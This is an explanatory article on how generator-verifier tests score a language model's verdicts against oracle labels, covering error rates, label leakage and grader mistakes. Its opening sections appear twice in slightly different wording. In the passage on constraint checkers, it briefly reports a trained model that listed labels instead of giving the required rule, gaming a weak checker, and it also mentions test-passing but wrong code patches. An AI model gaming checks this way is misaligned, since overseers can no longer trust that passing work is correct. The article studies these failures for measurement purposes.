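# Generator-verifier tests of language models: checking answers against known correct labels

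## The parts of the setup: generator, verifier and oracle label

A generator-verifier test measures how well a language model can judge answers. One model, the generator (called the solver in some papers), answers a set of questions. A second model, the verifier, reads each question with the generator's answer and gives a verdict, either accepting the answer as correct or rejecting it. Often a single model plays both roles under two different prompts. Each answer also has an oracle label, which records whether it is actually correct, based on a published solution, a program or an expert. The experimenter scores the verdicts against these labels.

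Researchers are interested in these tests because verifiers are already used to select answers, supervise models and produce training data. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, drew 64 answers to each problem and kept only those that a verifier accepted. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer at OpenAI that is the same underlying model as the company's code writer, Codex. The reviewer comments on 36% of the code changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and trained the model to prefer the accepted ones. Verifiers in everyday use judge work that has no answer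 key, so their error rates have to be estimated on questions whose correct answers are known.

### One puzzle and four outcomes

Knights and Knaves puzzles are a convenient example. Everyone is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the task is to work out who is which. In a puzzle with two people, A might say "B is a knave" and B might say "we are both knights".

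If A is a knave, A's statement is false, so B is a knight. B's claim that both are knights is then true, so A is a knight, which is a contradiction. A must therefore be a knight and B a knave. This makes B's claim false, as a knave's claim has to be.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, built a dataset of these puzzles with two to eight people, which Qi and colleagues also use. Write Kᵢ for "person i is a knight" and Sᵢ for that person's statement. An answer is a solution if Kᵢ and Sᵢ are both true or both false for every person:

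(K₁ ⇔ S₁) ∧ (K₂ ⇔ S₂) ∧ … ∧ (Kₙ ⇔ Sₙ)

Checking an answer therefore means substituting it in, one person at a time. It counts as correct only if it identifies everybody correctly.

Now suppose the generator gives a wrong answer, "A is a knave and B is a knight". A's line fits this answer, because A would be a knave and "B is a knave" would be false. B's line is inconsistent with it, because B would be a knight whose statement is false. A verifier that stopped after A's line would accept the answer. A careless verifier can also reject the correct answer, for instance by treating B's false statement as evidence of an error.

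Two kinds of answer and two possible verdicts give four outcomes. The table lists them with counts from a small experiment by Qi and colleagues. They gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers to puzzles of this type, and pooled repeated judgments of each answer into one verdict.

| Oracle label | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (A knight, B knave) | True positive: 26 | False negative: 24 |
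| Incorrect (A knave, B knight) | False positive: 21 | True negative: 29 |

Three rates follow from these counts:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, here 26 of 50, or 52%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts, 21 of 50, or 42%.
- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, 29 of 50, or 58%. It is always one minus the FPR.

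A TPR is informative only alongside the FPR, because the gap between them shows how well a verifier tells right answers from wrong ones. A verifier that accepted 40% of answers at random would have a TPR and an FPR of 40%, so a gap of zero. The gap is 10 points for Gemma 3 4B and 2 points for the smaller Gemma 3 1B, which accepted 16 of the correct answers and 15 of the incorrect ones. With only 50 answers of each kind, the standard error on the gap is about 10 points, so both results are compatible with guessing.

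TPR and FPR measure how often the verifier accepts correct and incorrect answers, respectively. The share of accepted answers that are correct (precision) and the improvement over the generator's own accuracy (verifier gain) also depend on how often the generator is right.

Which error costs more depends on the job. In training, as the Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, points out, a false positive rewards a wrong answer and a false negative penalizes a right one. Trębacz and colleagues tolerate an over-sensitive check during training, but want few false alarms from a reviewer that people use every day, since developers bypass a noisy tool. (In code review a "positive" is usually a reported bug. A false alarm there is a correct answer rejected here, that is, a false negative.)

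### Why the verifier does not get the label

Giving the verifier the correct answer would make the test nearly worthless. A verifier given "A knight, B knave" would only need to compare two short strings. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, likewise observes that checking a final answer in competition mathematics is trivial with the answer key. A high TPR and a low FPR would then not show how the model judges a question whose answer nobody has, which is the situation the test imitates.

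So only the experimenter sees the label. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) require of any method of choosing among answers that the reference answer "enters at scoring and nowhere else". Zhou and colleagues likewise gave their verifier no reference answer, though they chose problems with objective answers so that they could score it. The verifier prompt of Qi and colleagues contains only the puzzle, the proposed solution, an instruction to look for contradictions and missed cases, and two fixed phrases, one of which must end the response so that a program can read the verdict.

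### The two designs in symbols

In a single-turn check, the generator G draws k answers to a question q, and the verifier V labels each of them once, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject:

y₁, …, yₖ ~ G(· | q)

vᵢ = V(q, yᵢ)

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from", because a language model samples its words and can answer the same question differently each time. Nobody revises anything after the verdicts. If c(q, y) is the oracle label, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the rates become averages over all answers of one kind:

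TPR = E[V(q, y) | c(q, y) = 1]

FPR = E[V(q, y) | c(q, y) = 0]

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines the rates this way and allows a question to have more than one correct answer, as some of its Sudoku puzzles do.

In a feedback loop the generator gets another try. The verifier turns its judgment of the answer yₜ in round t into a piece of text, the feedback fₜ, and the generator draws its next answer given the question, its last answer and that feedback:

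yₜ₊₁ ~ G(· | q, yₜ, fₜ)

In the puzzle above, y₁ might be the wrong answer "A knave, B knight", and f₁ might be the feedback that B would then be a knight making a false statement. The generator reads both and tries again. Qi and colleagues leave the last answer out of their formula but include it in their revision prompt. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the generator the whole history of answers and feedback.

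*Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes a system for formal mathematics that uses a loop of this kind, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview as both generator and verifier. The generator drafts an informal proof, the verifier evaluates it three times, and the generator revises it until the verifier accepts it or 20 rounds have passed.

A single-turn check measures only the verifier's judgment. A loop's final accuracy also depends on whether the feedback describes the error usefully and whether the generator acts on it, so a low score does not show which of the three failed.

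### Three places where the oracle label can enter

The first place the label can be used is scoring, and every generator-verifier test requires it there. If the label is used only for scoring, the run goes exactly as it would on questions without known answers.

The label can also determine when a loop stops. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) followed earlier work in stopping the revisions as soon as an answer matched the label. They objected to this practice because someone who already has the correct answer has little reason to ask a model for it. The gains from revision disappeared when the models had to decide when to stop.

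Finally, the label can shape the feedback. Jiang and colleagues tested several strengths of feedback. The weakest was only a message that the answer was wrong. For the stronger versions, a model saw the correct answer and, where one existed, the full worked solution, and explained which step had failed. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the explanation. These experiments also used the label to stop the loop, so they used it in all three ways.

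Masking the final answer in feedback doesn't always hide it in a small puzzle. Suppose A says that B is a knave, and the proposed answer is "A knave, B knight". If the feedback mentions that A is telling the truth, it reveals that A is a knight and B is a knave without stating the final answer.

Results from these arrangements cannot be compared directly, even when the questions and models are the same. Suppose three loops each reach 80% accuracy. If the label was used only for scoring, 80% estimates how the loop would do on new questions of the same kind. If the label was used to decide when to stop, 80% is not such an estimate, because a generator could reach 100% on the two-person puzzle by its fourth attempt just by trying each of the four possible answers. If the label was used to write the feedback, 80% mostly measures how well the generator uses informed help. This last loop has no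 verifier in the sense used here, because the model that writes the feedback has seen the answer.

The phrase "oracle verifier" can be confusing. Qi and colleagues use it for a program that compares each answer with the known solution. The program replaces the verifier when they build training data for a comparison run, so no model judges the answers.

### Is judging easier than answering?

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Someone factoring 8,051 by hand can try the primes in order until the twenty-third, 83, divides it. Checking that 8,051 = 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a Knights and Knaves puzzle with eight people has 256 possible answers, but checking one takes eight substitutions. A good solver does not try all 256, but it still has to search, while the checker does not. Trębacz and colleagues make the same argument for code. They say that writing a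 correct change often requires a broad search, while showing that a change is faulty usually takes only a few well-aimed checks.

Whether checking an answer is easier than producing it depends on the task. Wei contrasts Sudoku, which is slow to solve and quick to check, with adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking amounts to doing the sum again. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

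A more serious problem is that these comparisons count the steps of a correct procedure, which a language model may not carry out. For Gemma 3 4B, verifying answers was not easier than generating them. As a generator, it solved 62% of the puzzles with two or three people. As a verifier, it gave the right verdict on 55% of the 100 answers in the table, where random guessing would get 50%. With the same TPR and TNR, about 54% of its verdicts would be right on a pool in which 62% of the answers are correct, fewer than if it accepted every answer. The much larger Gemma 3 27B did better, with 90% of its verdicts correct on a sample of 60 under one prompt, but only 68% under another.

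Training a model to answer questions doesn't reliably make it better at judging answers either. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and had them judge another model's solutions. Compared with the untrained models, judging accuracy rose by 0.4 points for the smallest and 4.4 for the largest, and fell by 4.6 for the one in between. Training the same models directly on judging their own answers raised judging accuracy by 16.7, 5.0 and 5.9 points respectively. The two skills are evidently related, but a high score on a benchmark is weak evidence that a model can check answers to its questions.

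The expectation holds up best for simple facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that state them. The models learned to tell true completions from false ones before they could produce the true ones, and the gap usually closed with more training. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on real stock prices and basketball scores. I would not rely on this too heavily for a generator-verifier test, though.

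## The parts of the setup: generator, verifier and oracle label

A generator-verifier test measures how well a language model can judge answers. One model, the generator, answers a set of questions. A second model, the verifier, reads each question with the generator's answer and gives a verdict, either accepting the answer as correct or rejecting it. The experimenter then compares each verdict with the oracle label, which marks whether the answer is actually correct, as determined by a published solution, a program or an expert. Often a single model plays both roles under two different prompts. Some papers call the generator the solver.

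Such tests are of interest because verifiers are already used to select answers, supervise models and produce training data. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) drew 64 answers to each problem and kept only those that a verifier accepted. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer at OpenAI that is the same underlying model as the company's code writer, Codex. The reviewer comments on 36% of the code changes that Codex wrote entirely on its own, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and trained the model to prefer the accepted ones. In everyday use there is no answer key, so a verifier's error rate has to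 be estimated on questions whose correct answers are known.

### One puzzle and four outcomes

Knights and Knaves puzzles are a convenient example. Each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the task is to work out who is which. In one puzzle with two people, A says "B is a knave" and B says "we are both knights".

If A is a knave, then A's statement is false, so B is a knight. But then B's statement is true, so A is a knight, a contradiction. A must therefore be a knight and B a knave. B's claim that both are knights is then false, as a knave's claim has to be.

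Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, built a dataset of these puzzles with two to eight people. Write Kᵢ for "person i is a knight" and Sᵢ for that person's statement. An answer is a solution if Kᵢ and Sᵢ are both true or both false for every person:

(K₁ ⇔ S₁) ∧ (K₂ ⇔ S₂) ∧ … ∧ (Kₙ ⇔ Sₙ)

An answer can therefore be checked by substitution, one person at a time. It counts as correct only if it identifies everyone correctly.

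The generator might instead give a wrong answer, "A is a knave and B is a knight". A's statement, "B is a knave", would then be false, as a knave's statement should be. But B would be a knight whose statement is false, which contradicts the rule that knights tell the truth. A verifier that checked only A's statement would accept this answer. A careless verifier can also reject the correct answer, for instance by treating B's false statement as a flaw.

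With two kinds of answer and two possible verdicts, there are four outcomes. The table names them and gives counts from a small experiment by Qi and colleagues. They gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers to puzzles from this dataset, and pooled repeated judgments of each answer into one verdict.

| Oracle label | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
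|---|---|---|
| Correct (such as A knight, B knave) | True positive: 26 | False negative: 24 |
| Incorrect (such as A knave, B knight) | False positive: 21 | True negative: 29 |

Three rates follow from these counts:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, here 26 of 50, or 52%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts, 21 of 50, or 42%.
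- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects, 29 of 50, or 58%. It is always one minus the FPR.

The difference between a verifier's TPR and its FPR shows how well it can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A verifier that accepted 40% of answers at random would have a TPR of 40%, but its FPR would also be 40%. The difference is 10 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B. It is 2 points for the smaller Gemma 3 1B, which accepted 16 of the correct answers and 15 of the incorrect ones. With only 50 answers of each kind, the standard error on the difference is about 10 points, so even the larger model's result is compatible with guessing.

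TPR and FPR measure how often the verifier accepts correct and incorrect answers, respectively. Precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and verifier gain (the improvement over the generator's own accuracy) depend on these two rates and also on how often the generator is right.

Which error costs more depends on the job. In training, as the Qwen Team (2026) points out in *The Verification Horizon*, a false positive rewards a wrong answer and a false negative penalizes a right one. Trębacz and colleagues tolerate an over-sensitive check during training, but want few false alarms from a reviewer that people use every day, since developers bypass a noisy tool. (In code review a "positive" is usually a reported bug. A false alarm there is a correct answer rejected here, that is, a false negative.)

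### Why the verifier does not get the label

The test would be nearly worthless if the verifier were given the correct answer. Given "A knight, B knave", it would only need to compare two short strings. Jason Wei (2025) makes the same point in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, where he notes that checking a final answer in competition mathematics is trivial with the answer key. A high TPR and a low FPR would then reveal nothing about how well the model checks answers when nobody has the correct one, which is the situation the test imitates.

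So only the experimenter uses the label. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, require that, in any method of choosing among answers, the reference answer "enters at scoring and nowhere else". Zhou and colleagues chose problems with objective answers so that they could score the verifier, but likewise gave the verifier no reference answer. Qi and colleagues' verifier prompt contains the puzzle, the proposed solution, an instruction to look for contradictions and missed cases, and two fixed phrases. The response must end with one of these phrases so that a program can read the verdict.

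### The two designs in symbols

In a single-turn check, the generator G draws k answers to a question q, and the verifier V labels each of them once, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject:

y₁, …, yₖ ~ G(· | q)

vᵢ = V(q, yᵢ)

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from", because a language model samples its words and can answer the same question differently each time. Nobody revises anything after the verdicts. If c(q, y) is the oracle label, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the rates become averages over all answers of one kind:

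TPR = E[V(q, y) | c(q, y) = 1]

FPR = E[V(q, y) | c(q, y) = 0]

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines the rates this way and allows a question to have more than one correct answer, since a Sudoku, for example, may have several solutions.

In a feedback loop the generator gets another try. The verifier turns its judgment of the answer yₜ in round t into a piece of text, the feedback fₜ, and the generator draws its next answer given the question, its last answer and that feedback:

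yₜ₊₁ ~ G(· | q, yₜ, fₜ)

In the puzzle above, y₁ might be the wrong answer "A knave, B knight" and f₁ the remark that B would then be a knight making a false statement. The generator reads both and tries again. Papers differ in what they give the generator. Qi and colleagues' formula leaves out the last answer, although their revision prompt includes it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, supply the whole history of answers and feedback.

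*Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes a system for formal mathematics that uses this kind of loop, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview as both generator and verifier. The generator drafts an informal proof, the verifier evaluates it three times, and the generator revises it until the verifier accepts it or 20 rounds have passed.

A single-turn check measures only the verifier's judgment, while the final accuracy of a loop also depends on whether the feedback describes the error usefully and whether the generator acts on it. A low score in a loop therefore does not show which of these went wrong.

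### Three places where the oracle label can enter

The first use of the label is scoring, which every generator-verifier test needs it for. If the label is used only for scoring, the run goes exactly as it would on questions without known answers.

Researchers can also use the label to decide when to stop a revision loop. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, followed earlier work in stopping as soon as the label showed that an answer was correct. They objected to this practice because someone who already knows the answer has little reason to ask a model for it. They also found that the gains from revision disappeared when the models had to decide for themselves when to stop.

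Finally, the label can shape the feedback. Jiang and colleagues tested several strengths of feedback, the weakest being only a message that the answer was wrong. For the stronger versions, a model received the correct answer and, where one existed, the full worked solution, then explained which step had failed. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the explanation. Jiang and colleagues also used the label to stop the loop, so they used it in all three places.

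Masking the final answer doesn't always hide it in a small puzzle. If A says that B is a knave, and the feedback on "A knave, B knight" mentions that A is telling the truth, it follows that A is a knight and B is a knave, even though the feedback never states this.

Results from these arrangements are not directly comparable, even when they come from the same questions and models. Suppose three loops each reach 80% accuracy. If the label was used only for scoring, 80% estimates how the loop would perform on new questions of the same kind. If the label was used to stop the loop, 80% is not such an estimate, because a generator that tried all four possible answers to the two-person puzzle would reach 100% by its fourth attempt. If the label shaped the feedback, 80% mostly measures how well the generator uses that feedback. When the feedback comes from a model that has seen the answer, there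 is no verifier in the usual sense.

The phrase "oracle verifier" can be confusing here. Qi and colleagues use it for a program that compares each answer with the known solution. This program replaces the verifier when they build training data for a comparison run, so no model judges the answers.

### Is judging easier than answering?

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. To factor 8,051 by hand, one can try dividing it by each prime in order until the twenty-third, 83, works. Checking that 8,051 = 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a Knights and Knaves puzzle with eight people has 256 possible answers, but checking any one of them takes eight substitutions. A good solver does not try all 256, but it still has to search. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the same is true of code, because writing a correct change often requires a broad search, while a few well-chosen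 checks are usually enough to show that a change is faulty.

The advantage depends on the task, however. Wei contrasts Sudoku, which is slow to solve and quick to check, with adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the answer often takes as much work as doing the sum. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

A more serious problem is that these comparisons count the steps of a correct procedure, which a language model may not follow. For Gemma 3 4B, verifying answers was not easier than solving the puzzles. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, it solved 62% of the puzzles with two or three people. When it verified the 100 answers in the table, 55% of its verdicts were correct, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. In a pool where 62% of the answers are correct, the same TPR and TNR would make about 54% of its verdicts correct, fewer than if it accepted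 every answer. The much larger Gemma 3 27B did better, with 90% of its verdicts correct on a sample of 60 under one prompt, though only 68% under another.

Training a model to answer questions does not reliably make it better at judging answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and then had them judge another model's solutions. Judging accuracy rose by 0.4 points for the smallest model and 4.4 for the largest, but fell by 4.6 for the middle one. Training the models to judge their own answers instead raised judging accuracy for all three, by 5.0 to 16.7 points. A high score on a set of questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can check answers to those questions.

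The expectation holds up best for simple facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that state them. The models learned to tell true completions from false ones before they could produce the true ones, and the gap usually closed with more training. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on real stock prices and basketball scores. But the experimenters supplied the false completions in these experiments. In a generator-verifier test, a model generates the wrong answers. If the same model is the verifier, whatever made those answers plausible enough to generate may well lead it to accept them.

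The Qwen Team argues that the old intuition is now reversed for coding agents, because producing a sophisticated program has become easy and checking it reliably is harder. Much of their argument rests on the gap between what a user wants and what any test or rubric can capture. This gap is as much a problem for the oracle label as for the verifier, because it leaves unclear what a correct answer would be. The two-person puzzle has no such gap, since two substitutions show whether an answer is right.

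## Choosing the questions and making the oracle labels

How reliable the labels can be depends largely on the questions. Few tasks have labels as reliable as those for Knights and Knaves puzzles. For most questions, a program, a model or an expert has to decide whether an answer is correct, and sometimes gets it wrong. These mistakes distort the verifier's measured error rates.

### What makes a good question

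Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 could check its own answers. Models have improved a great deal since, but the criteria for choosing tasks are still useful. A program should be able to generate new questions and make them easier or harder. Each question should have many possible answers and a formal test of correctness. The Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24, met these criteria. So did graph coloring, in which no two connected points of a network may share a color. Knights and Knaves puzzles also meet them, and adding people makes the puzzles harder.

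New questions matter because a model may have memorized old ones, and a verifier that remembers the answer has the same advantage as one that sees the label. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, cites an experiment by Wu and colleagues on MATH-500, a popular set of competition problems. Given 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the set, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

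Whether a question counts as new depends on the model. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems, excludes problems whose solution appeared before a model's training cutoff or came from an earlier model in the same line. With a cutoff at the end of June 2026, that leaves 15 problems for OpenAI's models and 30 for Anthropic's.

Experts can write new questions when programs are unable to generate them. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for research problems with unpublished solutions that were easy to verify and hard to guess. Many contributors took a problem from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that the old answer gave no clue to the new one. One moved a calculation from a five-dimensional spacetime to a four-dimensional one. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so leaks remain possible.

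Lucky guesses are less likely when a question has many possible answers. Guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, and a generator in a feedback loop can solve multiple-choice questions by elimination.

The questions should also be neither too easy nor too hard for the generator. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.5 scores 97% on the American mathematics contests AIME and HMMT. At that accuracy, 1,000 answers would include only 30 wrong ones. If the verifier accepts 40% of them, the standard error on its FPR is about 9 percentage points. At 60% accuracy, 400 answers would be wrong and the standard error would be about 2.4 points. Questions that the generator almost always gets wrong leave too few correct answers to estimate the TPR precisely. The right difficulty therefore depends on the generator. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems in *TheoPhysEval*,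 which leaves only one wrong answer to test a verifier on, while GLM 5.3 solved 21.

### Constraint checkers and proof checkers

The sources of labels below are listed roughly from most to least trustworthy. The first is a constraint checker, a program that tests an answer directly against the conditions in the question. For graph coloring, Stechly and colleagues used a single loop that goes through the connections and rejects the answer if any connection has the same color at both ends.

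Such a checker needs no stored solution, which helps when a question has more than one correct answer. Suppose A says "B is a knight" and B says "A is a knight". They could both be knights or both be knaves. A program that compared answers with the stored solution "both knights" would label "both knaves" incorrect, but substituting each answer into the statements shows that both are valid.

Constraint checkers go wrong when they test less than the question requires. In a Game of 24 with the numbers 1, 1, 4 and 6, the expression 4 × 6 has the right value but leaves out two numbers, so the checker must also confirm that each number is used exactly once. A coloring checker that tested only whether connected points had different colors would accept a different color for every point, however few colors the question allowed. Training can teach models to exploit such gaps. Gupta and Joshi describe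 a logic benchmark that required a general rule but checked only the labels the rule assigned to examples. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one trained model listed the labels instead of giving a rule.

For mathematical proofs, the most reliable labels come from proof assistants such as Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For instance, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a careless translation can make a false claim provable. If the assumptions contradict each other, any statement can be proved from them. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman audited five Lean benchmarks and reported 4,833 problems with the statements or the surrounding software, as summarized by Gupta and Joshi. Some of these problems made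 questions trivial, and others made them unprovable.

*OpenFrontiers* has several safeguards against this. Its grader bans the keyword that lets Lean skip a proof, permits only three standard axioms, and compares the statement proved with the reference statement. A second, independent checker must then accept the proof. If somebody proves the opposite of the reference answer, the problem is frozen until a reviewer examines the statement.

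### Unit tests and answer matching

Unit tests run a program on selected inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they miss any error that those inputs do not trigger. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, 80 times as many tests, models' measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%. On 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software repositories, an attacker that kept trying found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Having models write more tests does not easily fix this, because 61.9% of the repair tests they wrote in the same study, which Gupta and Joshi cite, were defective and rejected the correct patch.

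Many mathematics questions have a short final answer, which a program can compare with a reference. Symbolic graders such as Math-Verify try to recognize different ways of writing the same answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested Math-Verify and two similar programs on answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. They used GPT-4o's judgments as the correct labels, after finding that these agreed closely with human judgments on 1,000 examples. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. On general science questions, Math-Verify accepted 47% of the correct answers. Such programs can fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or 180 minutes with 3 hours. The programs also rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger generators,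 which solve questions with more complicated answers.

A grading program's settings matter as much as the choice of program. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common mathematics graders checked the same answers, all provably equal to the reference, and accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. One configuration accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

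Chandra and colleagues avoided comparing formulas by giving the generator a value for every quantity, including irrelevant ones, and asking for a number. Exact match, the simplest method, accepts an answer only if it is the same string of characters as the reference. It works for AIME, where every answer is a whole number, and for Knights and Knaves if the prompt fixes the format. On other questions it can reject a correct answer written differently, such as "0.5" when the reference is "1/2".

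### Models and experts as graders

A language model given the reference answer can recognize equivalent answers that fixed rules miss. This model is a grader, not a verifier, because its task is to compare two answers. Gupta and Joshi compiled the error rates in the table from measurements by Cai and colleagues, El Mansouri and colleagues, and Zhang.

| Grader | Tested on | Correct answers rejected | Incorrect answers accepted | Measured by |
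|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | Cai and colleagues |
| Language model | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | Cai and colleagues |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score answers | Questions with artificially corrupted answers | 39.2% | 2.0% | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Original unit tests | MBPP programming tasks | Not given | 15.3% | Zhang |

The MBPP figure uses a longer set of tests as the ground truth. Zhang inspected the programs that passed only the original tests and found that about half were correct, so the real rate is probably nearer 8%.

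Rule-based graders mostly err by rejecting correct answers and language models by accepting wrong ones, but AceMath-7B-RM is an exception. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction in which a grader errs depends on what it checks and who built it. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, compared several rule-based graders and one model with human labels and found that the most accurate grader differed between categories of answer.

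A sensible compromise is to apply the rules first and use a model to check only the answers the rules reject. In tests by Huang, Zeng and colleagues, this method accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers, and more than 98% of the answers it accepted were still correct.

A model grader needs its own test before anyone relies on it. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) shows a way to do this with little effort. The experimenters took questions with known answers and made exact answers, differently formatted ones, answers that were off by one, and empty ones. Some model graders accept empty answers, so a program should reject those first.

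For a full proof, the reference may be a marking scheme, which can mislead the grader. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a flawed proof that a human marked 2 out of 7. A model gave it an average mark of 1.94 over 16 attempts without the scheme, but an average of 7 with it. Each line of the scheme described a part of the correct proof, and the flawed proof had parts that looked similar. This is a single case, however.

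Experts can judge things that no program can, and they usually write the reference answers that everyone else uses, but they also make mistakes. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) notes that Epoch AI's review of FrontierMath, a set of 350 difficult problems written by mathematicians, found errors in 42% of them. In *TheoPhysEval*, several of the problems that GPT-6 Astra seemed to have failed had subtle errors in their original solutions, which Chandra and colleagues found when they consulted the contributors. Once the experts had corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every such case.

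For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists examine 308 apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks. Only 19 were real model errors. In 194 cases the question or its reference answer was flawed, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6), although it equals the reference answer, √6P/18. These numbers do not give the benchmarks' overall error rates, because on four of the six the physicists saw only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. But on CMT-Benchmark they reviewed all 50 questions, repairing 29 and dropping one.

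### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Even a perfect final-answer label doesn't show how the generator reached the answer. In the first puzzle above, where B claims that both people are knights, a generator might decide that B sounds boastful and must be a knave, which would make A a knight. The answer is correct even though the reasoning is worthless. If the verifier rejects the solution because of its reasoning, the experimenter will count a sensible verdict as a false negative.

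Models often reach correct answers through faulty reasoning on difficult questions. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human reviewers checked solutions to 146 olympiad-style problems. Models gave the correct final answer to 117 of them, but only 49.6% of those solutions had sound reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports faulty reasoning behind 13.8% of GPT-5's correct answers and 48% of o4-mini's. That test used 32 questions, all chosen because another model had reached the right answer only by faulty reasoning, so the rates on ordinary questions may well be lower.

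Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, used a panel of three models to look for shortcuts in 3,528 solutions to hard science and mathematics problems. The panel flagged 44.1% of GPT-4.1's correct answers, the highest share for any model, and 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, the lowest. Ren and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because the panel found only 61% of the shortcuts that experts had identified. But it also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered clean. If both rates held for all the solutions, false alarms would outnumber missed shortcuts for any model that used shortcuts in fewer than about 30% of its correct answers, so the smaller figures could be too high. Gemini's figure may instead be too low, because Gemini was on the panel and could not judge its own solutions, so both of the other models had to agree before the panel flagged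 one.

A shortcut in this sense can be valid. One solution found six consecutive primes with a given product by searching near the product's sixth root. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended derivation, but the search does establish the answer, since every number has only one prime factorization.

The experimenter should therefore decide in advance whether the verifier will judge the final answer or the whole solution, and state this in the prompt. Judging whole solutions requires labels for the reasoning, which usually come from experts or formal proofs.

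### How label errors distort the scores

A few wrong labels can make an excellent verifier look poor. Suppose a verifier is perfect, but 5% of the labels are flipped at random. The table shows what happens with 2,000 answers from each of two generators.

| | Generator right 80% of the time | Generator right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| Incorrect answers | 400 | 100 |
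| Correct answers labeled incorrect | 80 | 95 |
| Incorrect answers labeled incorrect | 380 | 95 |
| Apparent FPR | 80 / 460 = 17% | 95 / 190 = 50% |

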